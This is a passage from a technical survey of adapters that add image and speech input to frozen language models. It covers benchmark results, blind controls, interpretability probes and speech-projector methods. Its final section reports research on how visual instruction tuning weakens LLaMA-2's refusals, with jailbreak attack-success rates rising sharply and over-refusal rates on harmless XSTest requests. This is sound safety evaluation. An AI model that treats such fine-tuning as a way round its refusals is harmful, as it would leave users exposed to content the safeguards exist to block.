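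| Model | MMMU-Pro before | MMMU-Pro after | MMMU after | Single-image BLINK after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5 | 31.9 | 49.1 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.6 | 41.3 | 63.0 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.5 | 45.3 | 62.6 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.4 | 43.4 | 64.2 | 52.6 |

Before reinforcement learning, the two small models reasoned in only 19% and 26% of their MMMU-Pro answers, and the two larger ones in 81% and 62%. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from restoring reasoning. It is unclear whether training on the maths pictures improved how the projector processes images.

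### Results against blind controls

The team gave the same system every question again without the image. They also repeated the whole experiment on Nemotron-3-Ultra, an NVIDIA model with 550 billion parameters. BLINK is a set of 14 visual tasks, such as judging which of two points is nearer to the camera. Six tasks use one image per question and eight use several.

| Test | Random guessing | GLM-5.2 blind | GLM-5.2 with images | Nemotron blind | Nemotron with images |
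|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4 | 63.6 | 71.4 | 60.9 | 67.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2 | 42.3 | 56.8 | 39.7 | 56.9 |
| BLINK, one image | 41.9 | 41.7 | 50.9 | 41.2 | 56.6 |
| BLINK, several images | 37.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 46.9 |

GLM-5.2 answers almost two thirds of the MMMU questions correctly without the images, so the projector is responsible for only about 8 of the combined system's 71 points. On MMMU-Pro, which has more answer options, images add 14.5 points. On BLINK, the system does no better than guessing without images, so any gain there must come from them.

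Images helped most on questions about spatial relations (up 24.4 points) and relative depth (up 20.2 points). The score for locating objects rose by only 4.1 points. On questions about which of two surfaces is darker, the score fell by 14.1 points to 28.4%. The team attributes this to GLM's reasoning, which can cause the model to change a right answer to a wrong one. Among the MMMU subjects, accounting rose from 36.7% to 56.7%, because the numbers needed for the answer are often only in the picture. Art fell from 63.3% to 56.7%, but that is only about two questions out of 30.

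With several images, GLM-5.2 gained 1.8 points, within the margin of error. The scoring program found no answer in 44.5% of its replies, against 1.7% without images, and picked an option at random in those cases. If the random picks were right 37.1% of the time, the readable answers were right about 42% of the time, only slightly above the blind score. Fixing the unreadable replies would therefore probably not raise the score much.

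All training examples contained a single image, and the team concludes that models of any size do not learn to compare images from such training. Nemotron does not fit this conclusion well, because it gained 8.8 points with several images even though 30% of its replies were unreadable. A large frozen model can apparently learn to compare images to some extent without seeing any examples of comparison.

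### How much the language model's size matters

All four Qwen3 models used the same encoder, training data and projector design. Their MMMU-Pro scores rose steeply up to 14 billion parameters and then levelled off. The two much larger models scored about 12 points higher, but they also used different training settings, a higher limit on answer length and newer language models, so size may not explain all of the gain. Single-image BLINK scores depended less on size. Qwen3-32B scored 52.6%, and GLM-5.2, with 23 times as many parameters, scored 50.9%.

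GLM-5.2 and Nemotron scored within 0.1 points of each other on MMMU-Pro. The team takes this as a sign that the test, not the language model, limits the scores. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* reports 79.4% for the model that the encoder came from, which contradicts that explanation. The same encoder can support a score more than 20 points higher when the whole system is trained on images. The gap more likely comes from the small amount of training, the frozen language model, or both.

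The team's later work with GLM-5.3 also suggests that 57% was not the limit. According to TMTPost's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？*, Zhipu released this model on 14 August 2026, keeping GLM-5.2's base and improving the model mainly through more training for coding, long agent tasks and cybersecurity. With the same projector recipe, GLM-5.3 scored 62.9% on MMMU-Pro with images and 41.9% without. The score without images was close to GLM-5.2's, so GLM-5.3 seems to make better use of the image tokens, although the test settings differed slightly.

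The team also altered the test images to see how much GLM-5.3 relies on them. Removing all colour, making the picture 50% brighter or adding moderate noise had no clear effect. Extreme noise lowered accuracy by 21.4 points to 41.3%, about what the model scores without an image.

By late November 2026, the leading models were far ahead of Baseten's system. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 89%. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 90.6% and Zhipu's low-priced GLM 5.3 Flash at 86.0%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated. Its scores run high, with Kimi K2.6 at 86.3%, seven points above Moonshot AI's own figure, perhaps because Vals AI's version, as it describes it, has four answer options. This uncertainty is too small to close the gap with Baseten's system,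 which leaves about a third more of the questions unanswered or wrong.

### Training the projector for one task

The team next trained GLM-5.2's projector further on 1,000 examples of a single visual task. They did this for each of nine tasks, and did the same with Qwen3-32B. They combined the pictures for each question into one image and took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. The table shows accuracy on the matching BLINK task.

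| Task | GLM-5.2 before | GLM-5.2 after | Qwen3-32B before | Qwen3-32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in two views | 26.2 | 56.4 | 26.2 | 53.5 |
| Visual similarity | 57.8 | 84.4 | 59.3 | 79.3 |
| Art style | 53.8 | 76.9 | 47.0 | 70.9 |
| Same part of two similar objects | 23.7 | 40.3 | 26.6 | 28.1 |
| Object localisation | 47.5 | 63.1 | 45.9 | 59.0 |
| Parts with the same function | 23.8 | 33.8 | 19.2 | 16.9 |
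| Relative reflectance | 27.6 | 35.8 | 29.9 | 41.8 |
| Jigsaw | 50.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 | 57.3 |
| Counting | 40.0 | 45.8 | 40.8 | 37.5 |

Most of these tasks require comparing pictures, which the original system could barely do. Neither the encoder nor GLM changed, so the encoder must already have been supplying the necessary information. The larger language model helped most with matching parts of different objects, which requires knowing what the parts are. Changes of five or six points may be due to chance, because a BLINK task has only about 136 questions on average and the team trained each projector once.

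Training on one task did little or no harm to the others. GLM-5.2's average on the remaining 13 tasks changed by between −0.2 and +7.4 points. But some of the learning was specific to how the training examples were made. Accuracy rose by 39 points on jigsaw questions built like the training examples, but by only 6 points on BLINK's own jigsaw questions.

### Do the image tokens already carry object concepts?

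Evidence from inside GLM-5.2 suggests that the encoder and projector produce image tokens that already contain concepts such as "dog", in a form that the model's 78 layers only have to translate into words. If the tokens contained only colours, edges and textures, the layers would have to work out that a patch shows a dog.

The logit lens is a common way to study this. Let $h_\ell$ be the vector at an image position in layer $\ell$, and $u_w$ the vector the model uses to score word $w$ at its output. The logit lens computes $u_w \cdot h_\ell$, as though layer $\ell$ were the last. For a photograph of a dog on grass, "grass" scored higher than "dog" until the middle layers, even on the patches showing the dog. This seems to show that recognition happens in the layers.

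But the early layers may represent a dog along a different direction from the output. The Baseten team therefore used a Jacobian lens, which replaces $u_w$ with

$$v_{w,\ell} = \mathrm{mean}\left(\frac{\partial\,(u_w \cdot h_{\text{final}})}{\partial h_\ell}\right)$$

averaged over 23 images. This is the direction in which a small change at layer $\ell$ most increases the final score of the word. If the remaining layers did nothing except swap two numbers in the vector, the logit lens would look in the wrong place until after the swap, while the Jacobian lens would take it into account. With this lens, "dog" won on the dog's patches from layer 12, while the grass still came out as "grass". In a further test with six photographs of dogs and six of cats, the Jacobian lens could tell the animals apart from the first layer.

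The Jacobian lens is limited as evidence because its calculation includes the later layers, so its results could reflect what those layers will make of a vector as well as what the vector already contains. The team also ran a simpler test that avoids this problem, training a linear classifier on the projector's output to separate object patches from background patches. The classifier ranked a random object patch above a random background patch 96% of the time, and using vectors from GLM's layers instead added at most three percentage points. However, telling an object from the background is easier than naming it.

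The strongest evidence comes from changing the vectors. The team added the Jacobian direction for "cat" at the image positions of dog photographs. The score for "cat" overtook that for "dog" in at least 22 of 24 cases, and GLM's answers changed to match. Random directions of the same size, or the output direction $u_{\text{cat}}$, changed at most one case, and adding the "cat" direction at the words of the question changed none. GLM still reported the dog's colour correctly in 11 of 12 cases, so the change affected the kind of animal but left other details alone.

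In the three smaller Qwen3 models, however, the same intervention changed at most one case in 12, and the Jacobian lens showed little in the early layers. These models also answered questions about the pictures correctly, so an adapter can work without image tokens that have such clear object directions.

In an example from the July version, the system named Stephen Hawking from a photograph 26% of the time, although his name appeared nowhere in the projector's training data. The name must have come from the language model, as when LLaVA named Elon Musk. This is consistent with the evidence for GLM-5.2.

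### What was cheap and what was borrowed

The experiments in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* covered seven language models and took a total of about 4,800 hours on H100 processors and 1,060 hours on newer ones, not counting preliminary and failed runs. At three dollars an hour, the H100 time costs about $14,400. Meta used about 40 times as many processor-hours to train the smaller Llama 3.2 vision model.

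The low cost depends on earlier spending by others. Moonshot AI made the encoder by further training one from Google, and the starting projector had already been trained with Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model. Kimi-K3 wrote the training conversations, and GPT-5.6 Luna checked the maths problems. The July version worked without Kimi's projector, so the encoder is probably the most important of these contributions. Anyone with the same released parts can repeat the work at a similar price, but that price is not an estimate of what it costs to teach a model to see from scratch.

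The system is also expensive to run. Its weights take up about 757 gigabytes, and Baseten recommends eight H200 or B200 GPUs. The addition makes most sense for someone who already runs GLM-5.2.

### Versions by other developers

Other developers have attached image encoders to GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)* uses the encoder from Google's Gemma 4 and a two-layer connector (5,376 to 8,192 to 6,144) with about 94 million weights. It also leaves GLM unchanged. Running the combined model takes about 1.4 terabytes of memory, so it needs eight B300-class processors or 16 processors with 141 gigabytes each. A compressed edition needs about 417 gigabytes but produces only about two tokens a second instead of 80.

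This version answered 468 of 900 MMMU questions correctly, or 52.0%, which is below the 63.6% that Baseten's team measured for GLM-5.2 without any images. The two scores are only roughly comparable, because Baseten used 805 questions, sampled tokens instead of always taking the most likely one, and allowed up to 131,072 tokens of output. Without a test of the model under the same settings but with no images, the 52.0% does not show that the images helped, and they may even have lowered the score.

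The page also warns that GLM's standard chat template replaces images with a notice that the model cannot see them. The server has to bypass this template for the image tokens to reach the model.

The developer 0xSero wanted GLM-5.2 to click on the right part of a computer screen. *fable-glm-vision* credits the method to Harry Partridge, one of the Baseten researchers. The projector processes each image patch separately through two layers, the first mapping 1,152 dimensions to 6,144 and the second 6,144 to 6,144, for a total of 44.8 million weights. To fit GLM onto four H100s, 0xSero kept only 32 of the 256 experts in each layer and stored the weights at four bits, which reduced the model to about 194 gigabytes. A training step took about 57 seconds, so a thousand steps took about 16 hours.

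*GLM-Local-Vision Checkpoint (Mixed Dataset Step 1000)* (2026) reports that the system produced a usable click on 46 of 50 screenshots. On a grid from 0 to 999 in each direction, the clicks landed an average of 564 units from the target. Two random points would be about 521 units apart on average, so the system had not learned to locate targets reliably. Four clicks came within 100 units, where chance would give one or two. The sudden drop in loss had not yet happened, and removing seven eighths of the experts had probably damaged the language model too.

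### Zhipu's own model with vision

Zhipu made GLM-5.4 available to subscribers on 23 November 2026. It is the first model in the company's main line to accept images. Zhipu already had separate image models, such as GLM-5V-Turbo, which learned from text and pictures together from the start of training, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5V-Turbo turns design mockups directly into executable front-end code*. Faisal (2026) reports in *Zhipu Ships GLM-5.4, a Loop Transformer Coding Model With Vision* that Zhipu continued training the GLM-5 base model, which has about 750 billion parameters, and made it run 28 of its layers twice. Zhipu plans to release the weights after finishing its safety work. Mistral began offering the model on its own servers on 2 December.

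TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) noted that Zhipu had not published benchmark results at launch, so it is too early to say how much better Zhipu's continued training works than Baseten's projector.

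## Speech and sound input

The number of vectors an audio encoder outputs grows with the length of the recording. The order of these vectors matters as much as word order in a sentence. A voice also conveys more than words, since "fine" can express agreement or annoyance depending on the tone.

Whisper's encoder turns ten seconds of speech into 500 vectors. Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, estimate that the average text token lasts about 320 milliseconds, so the transcript of those ten seconds has about 31 tokens. Joining each group of five neighbouring vectors into one leaves 100 vectors, still about three times the number of text tokens. For an hour-long meeting, the same shortening reduces 180,000 vectors to 36,000.

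Speech has one advantage over images for training a projector. A transcript gives the exact word pieces that the language model would have received as text, so the projector has a known target to learn from, which it lacks for a photograph.

### The SLAM recipe

The simplest speech adapter follows the SLAM recipe from *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for LLM with Strong ASR Capacity* (2024), where ASR stands for automatic speech recognition. It connects a frozen speech encoder to a frozen language model through a projector and trains only the projector. The first version used the HuBERT X-Large encoder and the Vicuna-7B chat model.

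Moumen, Sun and Woodland (2026) describe a common version in *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs*. The system concatenates each group of $k$ consecutive encoder vectors, much as patch merging does with neighbouring patches, and passes the result through a two-layer projector like LLaVA-1.5's. With $k = 5$, this produces ten audio tokens per second of speech. The language model receives these tokens followed by a written instruction, and training raises the probability it assigns to the correct transcript.

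Moumen and colleagues trained such projectors on 960 hours of audiobooks from the LibriSpeech collection, using two H100 processors. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The last column is for Loquacious, a mix of several other sources of English speech.

| Language model | LibriSpeech, clean | LibriSpeech, harder | Loquacious |
|---|---|---|---|
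| Qwen2.5-1.5B, frozen | 2.59% | 5.05% | 16.94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, frozen | 2.01% | 4.77% | 12.21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA | 1.70% | 3.56% | 10.99% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, frozen | 2.61% | 5.52% | 28.05% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, frozen | 2.65% | 5.03% | 20.50% |

The size of the language model hardly affects the error rate on clean audiobooks. On other speech, all the systems make several times as many errors, and LoRA removes only a small share of them. *Performance evaluation of SLAM-ASR* (2024) had already questioned whether the recipe was as strong as its first results suggested.

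Transcription also seems to need only part of the language model. Moumen and colleagues removed 43.8% of Llama-3.1-8B's layers and briefly retrained the projector and the layer after the cut. The error rate on clean speech rose only from 2.65% to 3.28%. A low transcription error rate is therefore weak evidence that a system can reason about what someone said.

Developers can try the recipe without writing much code. *SLAM-LLM* (2026) describes an open toolkit in which users specify the encoder, projector and language model in a configuration file. One example connects Whisper to Sailor-7B, a language model for Southeast Asian languages, through a single linear layer and adds LoRA.

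### Projectors compared for Granite-speech

*Granite-speech* (Saon, Dekel and colleagues at IBM, 2025) compared several projectors for an eight-billion-parameter Granite language model. All shortened the encoder's output fivefold, to ten audio tokens per second.

One candidate was a Q-Former, the module with learned queries from BLIP-2. An ordinary Q-Former outputs the same number of vectors for a second of speech as for an hour. Saon and colleagues therefore apply it to one short window at a time. With windows of $K$ encoder vectors and $N$ queries $Q$, window $i$ gives

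$$y_{(i-1)N+1}, \dots, y_{iN} = \text{Q-Former}(Q,\; x_{(i-1)K+1}, \dots, x_{iK})$$

If $K$ is 15 and $N$ is 3, each window covers 0.3 seconds and produces three audio tokens. Ten seconds of speech span 34 windows, the last only partly filled, and produce 102 tokens.

Another candidate used cross-attention to the language model's own embedding table to build each audio token from a weighted mixture of word embeddings. The table shows word error rates in percent. The last column averages all nine of IBM's test sets.

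| Projector | CommonVoice | LibriSpeech, harder | VoxPopuli | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Former, windows of 25 | 9.7 | 3.1 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Q-Former, windows of 15 | 9.6 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| Q-Former, windows of 10 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 8.4 |
| Two layers | 10.4 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Cross-attention to word embeddings | 10.4 | 3.4 | 7.2 | 8.8 |

The Q-Formers perform best, but the two-layer projector is only about 0.2 points behind. Learned queries did much worse than a two-layer projector in the *SAVERA* image experiments. The windows may explain why the results differ, since they keep the audio tokens in the order of the speech. IBM also had tens of thousands of hours of recordings, which gave the queries far more to learn from.

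The finished system adds a LoRA to the language model. IBM trained the LoRA and the projector together on 32 H100s. As in Phi-4-multimodal, the software switches the LoRA off for text. The model runs twice to answer a spoken question. It first transcribes the question with the LoRA on. The LoRA is then switched off, and the original model answers the transcript as it would any written question, so its text skills and trained refusals still apply. The second run takes extra time, and the transcript doesn't record the speaker's tone of voice.

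### Training mostly without the language model

In the SLAM recipe, every training step passes through all the language model's layers. *SpeechMapper* (Mohapatra, Zanon Boito and Calapodescu, 2026) avoids most of this computation by training the projector to reproduce the transcript's embeddings, which requires only the language model's embedding table.

The difficulty is that the projector outputs more vectors than the transcript has tokens. Suppose it outputs 62 vectors for a transcript of 31 tokens. The target is then the 31 word embeddings followed by 31 copies of the embedding of a padding token, which the language model can ignore. The loss is

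$$L = \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{word}} + (10-\alpha)\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{pad}} - \gamma\,L_{\cos}$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between output and target. The first term covers the words and the first padding token, and the second covers the remaining padding, which is easy to predict and would otherwise get too much weight. $L_{\cos}$ decreases as the direction of the output vectors gets closer to that of the targets.

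This stage took four days on four V100s, which are older GPUs. Mohapatra and colleagues then attached the frozen language model and trained the projector for another 1,000 steps, which took 1.5 hours on one A100. Training on transcripts alone at this point can make a system transcribe speech even when it is instructed to do something else. When they asked the Llama version for translations, only 56.6% of the replies were in the requested language. Keeping the embedding loss in the training mixture raised that share to 87%.

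In the first stage, encoders trained on speech alone gave considerably worse results than one trained for transcription and translation. CLIP's advantage over BEiT with a linear projector fits the same pattern.

*Align, Integrate, and Fire* (Issam, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) removes the padding. Its projector gives each vector $f_i$ a weight $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1 and emits an audio token whenever the running total of the weights reaches 1. If the first three weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the total passes 1 at the third vector. The first token is then $0.3f_1 + 0.5f_2 + 0.2f_3$, and the remaining 0.2 of the third vector's weight counts towards the next token.

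During training, an alignment algorithm called dynamic time warping matches each transcript token to a run of neighbouring vectors. The projector learns to make the average of each run, weighted by the $\alpha_i$, resemble the token's embedding, and to make the weights in each run sum to 1. The number of audio tokens exactly matched the number of transcript tokens in 82% to 84% of test recordings. The encoder's output shrinks by a factor of about 17.8, so 500 vectors become about 28.

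The projector has 96.6 million parameters, about a third of SpeechMapper's 277 million, and trains in six and a half hours on one A100. Both methods use only LibriSpeech for training. The table gives word error rates with Llama-3.1-8B. Seamless is a complete speech recogniser, and both projectors use its encoder.

| System | LibriSpeech, clean | VoxPopuli | FLEURS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seamless on its own | 2.7% | 8.9% | 8.1% |
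| SpeechMapper, first stage | 9.4% | 25.0% | 30.2% |
| SpeechMapper, both stages | 4.9% | 14.8% | 16.6% |
| Token alignment, first stage | 5.1% | 16.2% | 17.2% |
| Token alignment, both stages | 4.1% | 14.8% | 17.4% |

Token alignment performs much better than the other method before the language model is included in training. After both stages, the two are about equal outside LibriSpeech, so the main benefits of token alignment are shorter sequences and training that takes less compute. Its second stage also takes little compute because it runs only the first of the language model's 32 layers. Using more layers made transcription worse, but translation was best with 12.

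Issam and colleagues also report that token alignment beats SpeechMapper by about 12 points in translation on the CoVoST2 test. Part of this lead seems to come from how the two groups scored the test. Given written transcripts, the same Llama model scores 82.0 for German and 77.0 for Chinese in SpeechMapper's results, but 85.9 and 87.1 in Issam and colleagues' results. When each method is compared with its own group's transcript scores, SpeechMapper's first stage falls short by 14.9 points for German and 7.7 for Chinese, and token alignment falls short by 6.7 and 5.9. Token alignment is still better on this measure, but by less than 12 points.

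Pulling audio tokens towards word embeddings may also discard tone and emphasis. Issam and colleagues acknowledge this risk and did not test question answering.

### Training on the language model's own answers

Another way to use a transcript is to give it to the language model and train the projector to produce audio tokens that lead to the same response. Held, Li and colleagues built DiVA this way, keeping Llama 3 frozen (*Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data*, 2024).

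The first term in the loss compares the language model's last internal vector after the recording, $h_{\text{speech}}$, with the one after the transcript, $h_{\text{text}}$. The model computes its word probabilities as $\mathrm{softmax}(Oh)$ with a fixed matrix $O$, so equal vectors give equal probabilities. Comparing the vectors takes less computation than comparing probabilities for every word piece in the vocabulary. A second term pulls the last audio tokens towards the transcript's embeddings.

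Both terms were necessary. With only the embedding term, the answers were often incoherent. With only the term for $h$, the system replied to the speech and ignored written instructions. When asked to translate, it used the right language 1.4% of the time, compared with 74% for the full method.

DiVA was trained on only 3,500 hours of transcribed recordings of people reading sentences aloud. In a blind comparison with Qwen2-Audio, which was trained on far more speech, 53 people preferred DiVA's answers in 72% of 522 trials. But DiVA did no better than chance at detecting sarcasm. A transcript seldom shows whether the speaker was sarcastic, so DiVA could learn little about tone from target responses based on transcripts.

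*DeSTA2.5-Audio* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by describing the sound as well as the words. The description of a three-second clip might include the spoken sentence and note that the speaker sounds sad and talks quietly and slowly. Llama-3.1-8B answers a question about this description. The adapted model then receives the recording in place of the description and learns to give the same answer.

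The only trained part is a Q-Former of 131 million parameters, which takes input from four layers of Whisper's encoder. When a clip contains speech, the system also inserts Whisper's transcript as ordinary text, so some of its ability to handle spoken words comes from transcription. Lu and colleagues trained the Q-Former on 7,000 hours of audio for five days, using eight A100s.

The smaller runs used the same descriptions and questions and differed only in which model wrote the answers. Dynamic-SUPERB covers 48 speech tasks. The multi-step questions, from the SAKURA test, require recognising a sound and then reasoning about it, for instance identifying an animal from its call and then deciding whether it is a mammal. The last column gives the share of formatting instructions that the system followed.

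| Answers written by | Llama-3.1-8B | Dynamic-SUPERB | Multi-step questions | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | Frozen | 66.10 | 61.25 | 91.51 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Frozen | 69.44 | 67.35 | 89.73 |
| Gemma3-12B | Frozen | 58.18 | 32.25 | 90.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Frozen | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 69.43 | 52.85 | 84.07 |

When the projector was trained on Qwen's answers with Llama frozen, the system began to produce repetitive nonsense after the fourth pass over the data. LoRA prevented the collapse, but the model followed fewer instructions. Lu and colleagues argue that training is wasted on teaching the projector to imitate a style foreign to Llama. Baseten's projector for GLM-5.2 similarly learned from its training conversations to answer without reasoning.

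But unfamiliar style cannot be the whole explanation. By Lu and colleagues' measure, Gemma's answers were less like Llama's than Qwen's were, yet training on Gemma's answers did not collapse. Answers from the larger Llama worked about as well as the model's own, so answers from a closely related model seem to be good enough.

*Language-Aware Distillation for Multilingual Instruction-Following Speech LLMs with ASR-Only Supervision* (Gopal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended DiVA's method to six languages with 5,870 hours of transcribed speech. A single set of queries for all languages worked poorly for some. Using a separate set for each language, with a small network to choose between them, raised scores for open-ended requests in Indonesian from 3.04 to 3.71 out of 5.

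### Spoken answers from a frozen model

In *Freeze-Omni*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) added spoken input and output to Qwen2-7B without changing its weights. They first trained the encoder as a speech recogniser, then trained it and the adapter through the frozen language model on 110,000 hours of transcribed speech. At that point, the system could only transcribe. To make it answer, they trained a few vectors placed before each question, using 60,000 conversations in which Qwen2 had written the answers.

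For output, the language model still writes text. A separate speech decoder of about 120 million parameters takes the text tokens and the language model's internal vectors and predicts 40 sound codes per second, each from a list of 1,024. Another network turns the codes into sound. Using the internal vectors made the speech clearer, lowering the share of characters that a speech recogniser got wrong from 5.03% to 3.71% in one setting. Wang and colleagues estimate a typical delay of 1.2 seconds before the reply starts.

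| Test | Qwen2-7B, written questions | Freeze-Omni, spoken questions |
|---|---|---|
| Web Questions | 45.13% | 44.73% |
| LLaMA-Questions | 77.67% | 72% |
| Trivia QA | 63.93% | 53.88% |

Wang and colleagues' description of the system as equally intelligent in speech and text fits the first row but not the last, where accuracy fell by ten points. Since the weights are the same, the loss must come from the input. Trivia questions contain many unusual names, which the encoder may often get wrong.

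### The gap between spoken and written questions

Cuervo and colleagues measured this kind of loss on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. They define the gap as the original language model's accuracy on written questions minus the adapted model's accuracy on the same questions when spoken. Random guessing would score 33.3% on average.

| System | Accuracy on spoken questions | Gap | Loss on written questions |
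|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, then Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 2.2 | None |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7% | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| SALAD-7B | 75.4% | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| SALAD-3B | 72.0% | 4.6 | −0.5 |
| GLM-4-Voice-9B | 63.4% | 20.1 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 53.7% | 17.8 | 2.2 |
| DiVA | 52.6% | 26.1 | 3.0 |

SALAD is the group's own system. The last column shows how much accuracy each model lost on written questions through speech training, so a negative number is a gain.

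Cuervo and colleagues attribute the gap to two causes. Forgetting is the change in the model's predictions for text. Misalignment is the difference between its predictions for speech and for the same words as text. Write $Q$ for the original model's probabilities, $P$ for the adapted model's, $w$ for the text and $c$ for the version with speech. Then

$$F = \sum D\big(Q(\cdot \mid w)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid w)\big), \qquad M = \sum D\big(P(\cdot \mid w)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

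where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ. A truly frozen language model has $F = 0$, so only misalignment can lower its score.

By this account, GLM-4-Voice's problem is mostly forgetting, and Qwen2-Audio's is almost entirely misalignment. Among the models the group trained itself, misalignment explained 75% of the variation in spoken accuracy, and forgetting explained little more.

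DiVA's last place is surprising because people often preferred it to Qwen2-Audio. It was trained on single sentences, which may not have prepared it for the worked examples in each test prompt. Its drop in performance on written questions is also surprising, because Held and colleagues describe Llama as frozen. However, Cuervo and colleagues found that the weights in the published version differ from Llama-3.1-8B's. Comparing the weight files can show whether a model described as frozen has changed.

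Much of the misalignment seems to come from narrow training data. When the group sorted text and speech into 64 topics, the speech collections covered only a few of them well. Misalignment grew as a model trained to predict the next word on such speech, but fell when the model was trained to match the original model's probabilities, even on the same data.

SALAD combines this second kind of training with a small amount of synthetic speech on the topics where misalignment is worst. For the three-billion-parameter version, accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, rose from 65.5% to 76.7%. With the same amount of synthetic speech on random topics, accuracy was 71.9%. SALAD also tunes the language model and uses more than 140,000 hours of natural speech, so it is not a small-adapter method. But its results suggest that a projector trained on audiobooks could fail on spoken chemistry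 questions that the language model can answer in writing.

### Sounds other than speech

Whisper's encoder was trained to predict words, a task that seldom requires distinguishing a violin from a cello. Encoders such as CED and Dasheng suit general sounds better, at least when used on their own. Tonmoy and colleagues cite a comparison in which systems with a very light projector were tested on finding the recording that matched a caption. CED scored 58.6, Dasheng 55.8 and a small Whisper model 46.5.

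Tonmoy and colleagues found the reverse order when they connected two encoders to their frozen embedding model. The right caption was among the first ten results 63.1% of the time with a Whisper-derived encoder from Qwen2.5-Omni, compared with 46.9% with Dasheng. However, the Whisper-derived encoder is about seven times as large and had already been trained to feed a Qwen language model, and either advantage could explain the result. In another study they cite, an encoder for sound events scored higher than a Whisper-type encoder at writing captions, 49.6 to 44.8, with the same connector. Both types are therefore worth testing on sounds with the language model that will be used.

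Tonmoy and colleagues think the frozen layers are the main bottleneck because they never learned to process audio. DeSTA2.5 shows that frozen layers can still do a lot with audio. Lu and colleagues compared Llama's vectors for recordings with its vectors for descriptions such as "There is a cat". The match was near chance in the early layers and improved sharply around layer 22 of 32, so Llama does connect sounds to words, but only in its later layers.

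Audio input helps DeSTA2.5 more with environmental sounds than with music. MMAU is a multiple-choice test with separate parts for speech, environmental sounds and music. On the last two parts, Llama with only a Whisper transcript is close to a control without audio, since a transcript of rain or a guitar contains almost nothing useful. It scored 38.4% on sounds and 46.4% on music, while DeSTA2.5 scored 60.7% and 52.7%, gains of about 22 and 6 points. DeSTA2.5's training data included 1,000 hours of environmental sounds but only 500 hours of music.

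### Transcribing first

A builder who only wants to ask questions aloud may not need an adapter. Transcribing the speech with Whisper and giving the transcript to the released model takes no training. The model also receives text, the form of input on which it learned to refuse harmful requests. This approach had the smallest gap in Cuervo and colleagues' tests. Lu and colleagues compared it with DeSTA2.5, using the same Llama model for both.

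| Test | Whisper, then Llama | DeSTA2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| VoiceBench, spoken requests | 77.48 | 74.52 |
| MMAU, speech | 57.96 | 59.16 |
| Dynamic-SUPERB, content of speech | 73.05 | 88.95 |
| Dynamic-SUPERB, emotion and other vocal cues | 40.50 | 63.71 |
| Dynamic-SUPERB, identifying speakers | 43.50 | 56.10 |

Transcribing speech first works better for ordinary spoken requests but much worse when the voice matters. SpeechMapper gave a similar result for questions about spoken passages. With Llama, transcribing first answered 85.6% correctly, while SpeechMapper answered 72.3% correctly without training on such questions and 87.9% with it.

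Some speech models may in effect be transcribing their input. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compares speech models with pipelines that first transcribe the speech, then give the text to the same language model. Ultravox behaved almost identically to its pipeline, while Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently. The models' internal vectors still carried information about how the speaker talked, but the models failed to use it. The paper attributes this to the training objectives, which is consistent with DiVA's failure on sarcasm.

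The evidence on background noise is mixed. In the same paper, pipelines did better than speech models in noise. But *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Omni beat a pipeline of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B at every noise level. Its F1 score, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the words of an answer match the correct one, was 0.058 higher on average on noisy recordings and 0.112 higher in the worst noise. A language model can't recover the original sound from a wrong transcript, whereas audio tokens may keep some of the ambiguity. Qwen2.5-Omni's training used a very large amount of audio, though, so a small projector on a frozen model may not have the same advantage.

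## Refusals after the language model's own weights are tuned

Visual instruction tuning can weaken a language model's refusals as well as its text skills. The simplest way to measure this is to give the original and adapted models the same text-only requests, so any difference in their answers comes from the changed weights.

### LLaMA-2 before and after training on images

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, ran this comparison on LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, which Meta had trained extensively to refuse harmful requests. They followed LLaVA-1.5's two stages and used LLaVA's data, but first removed every example that either of two classifiers flagged as harmful. Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, checked every question and answer, and another classifier checked the images. In the second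 stage they tuned the whole language model. The training took about six hours on four H100s.

| Test | Original | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, SorryBench (text) | 6.5% | 26.2% |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak (text) | 10.9% | 58.1% |
| Attack success, both text tests | 10.4% | 54.4% |
| Attack success, three tests with images | – | 96.2% |
| Refusals of harmless requests, XSTest | 68.0% | 19.6% |

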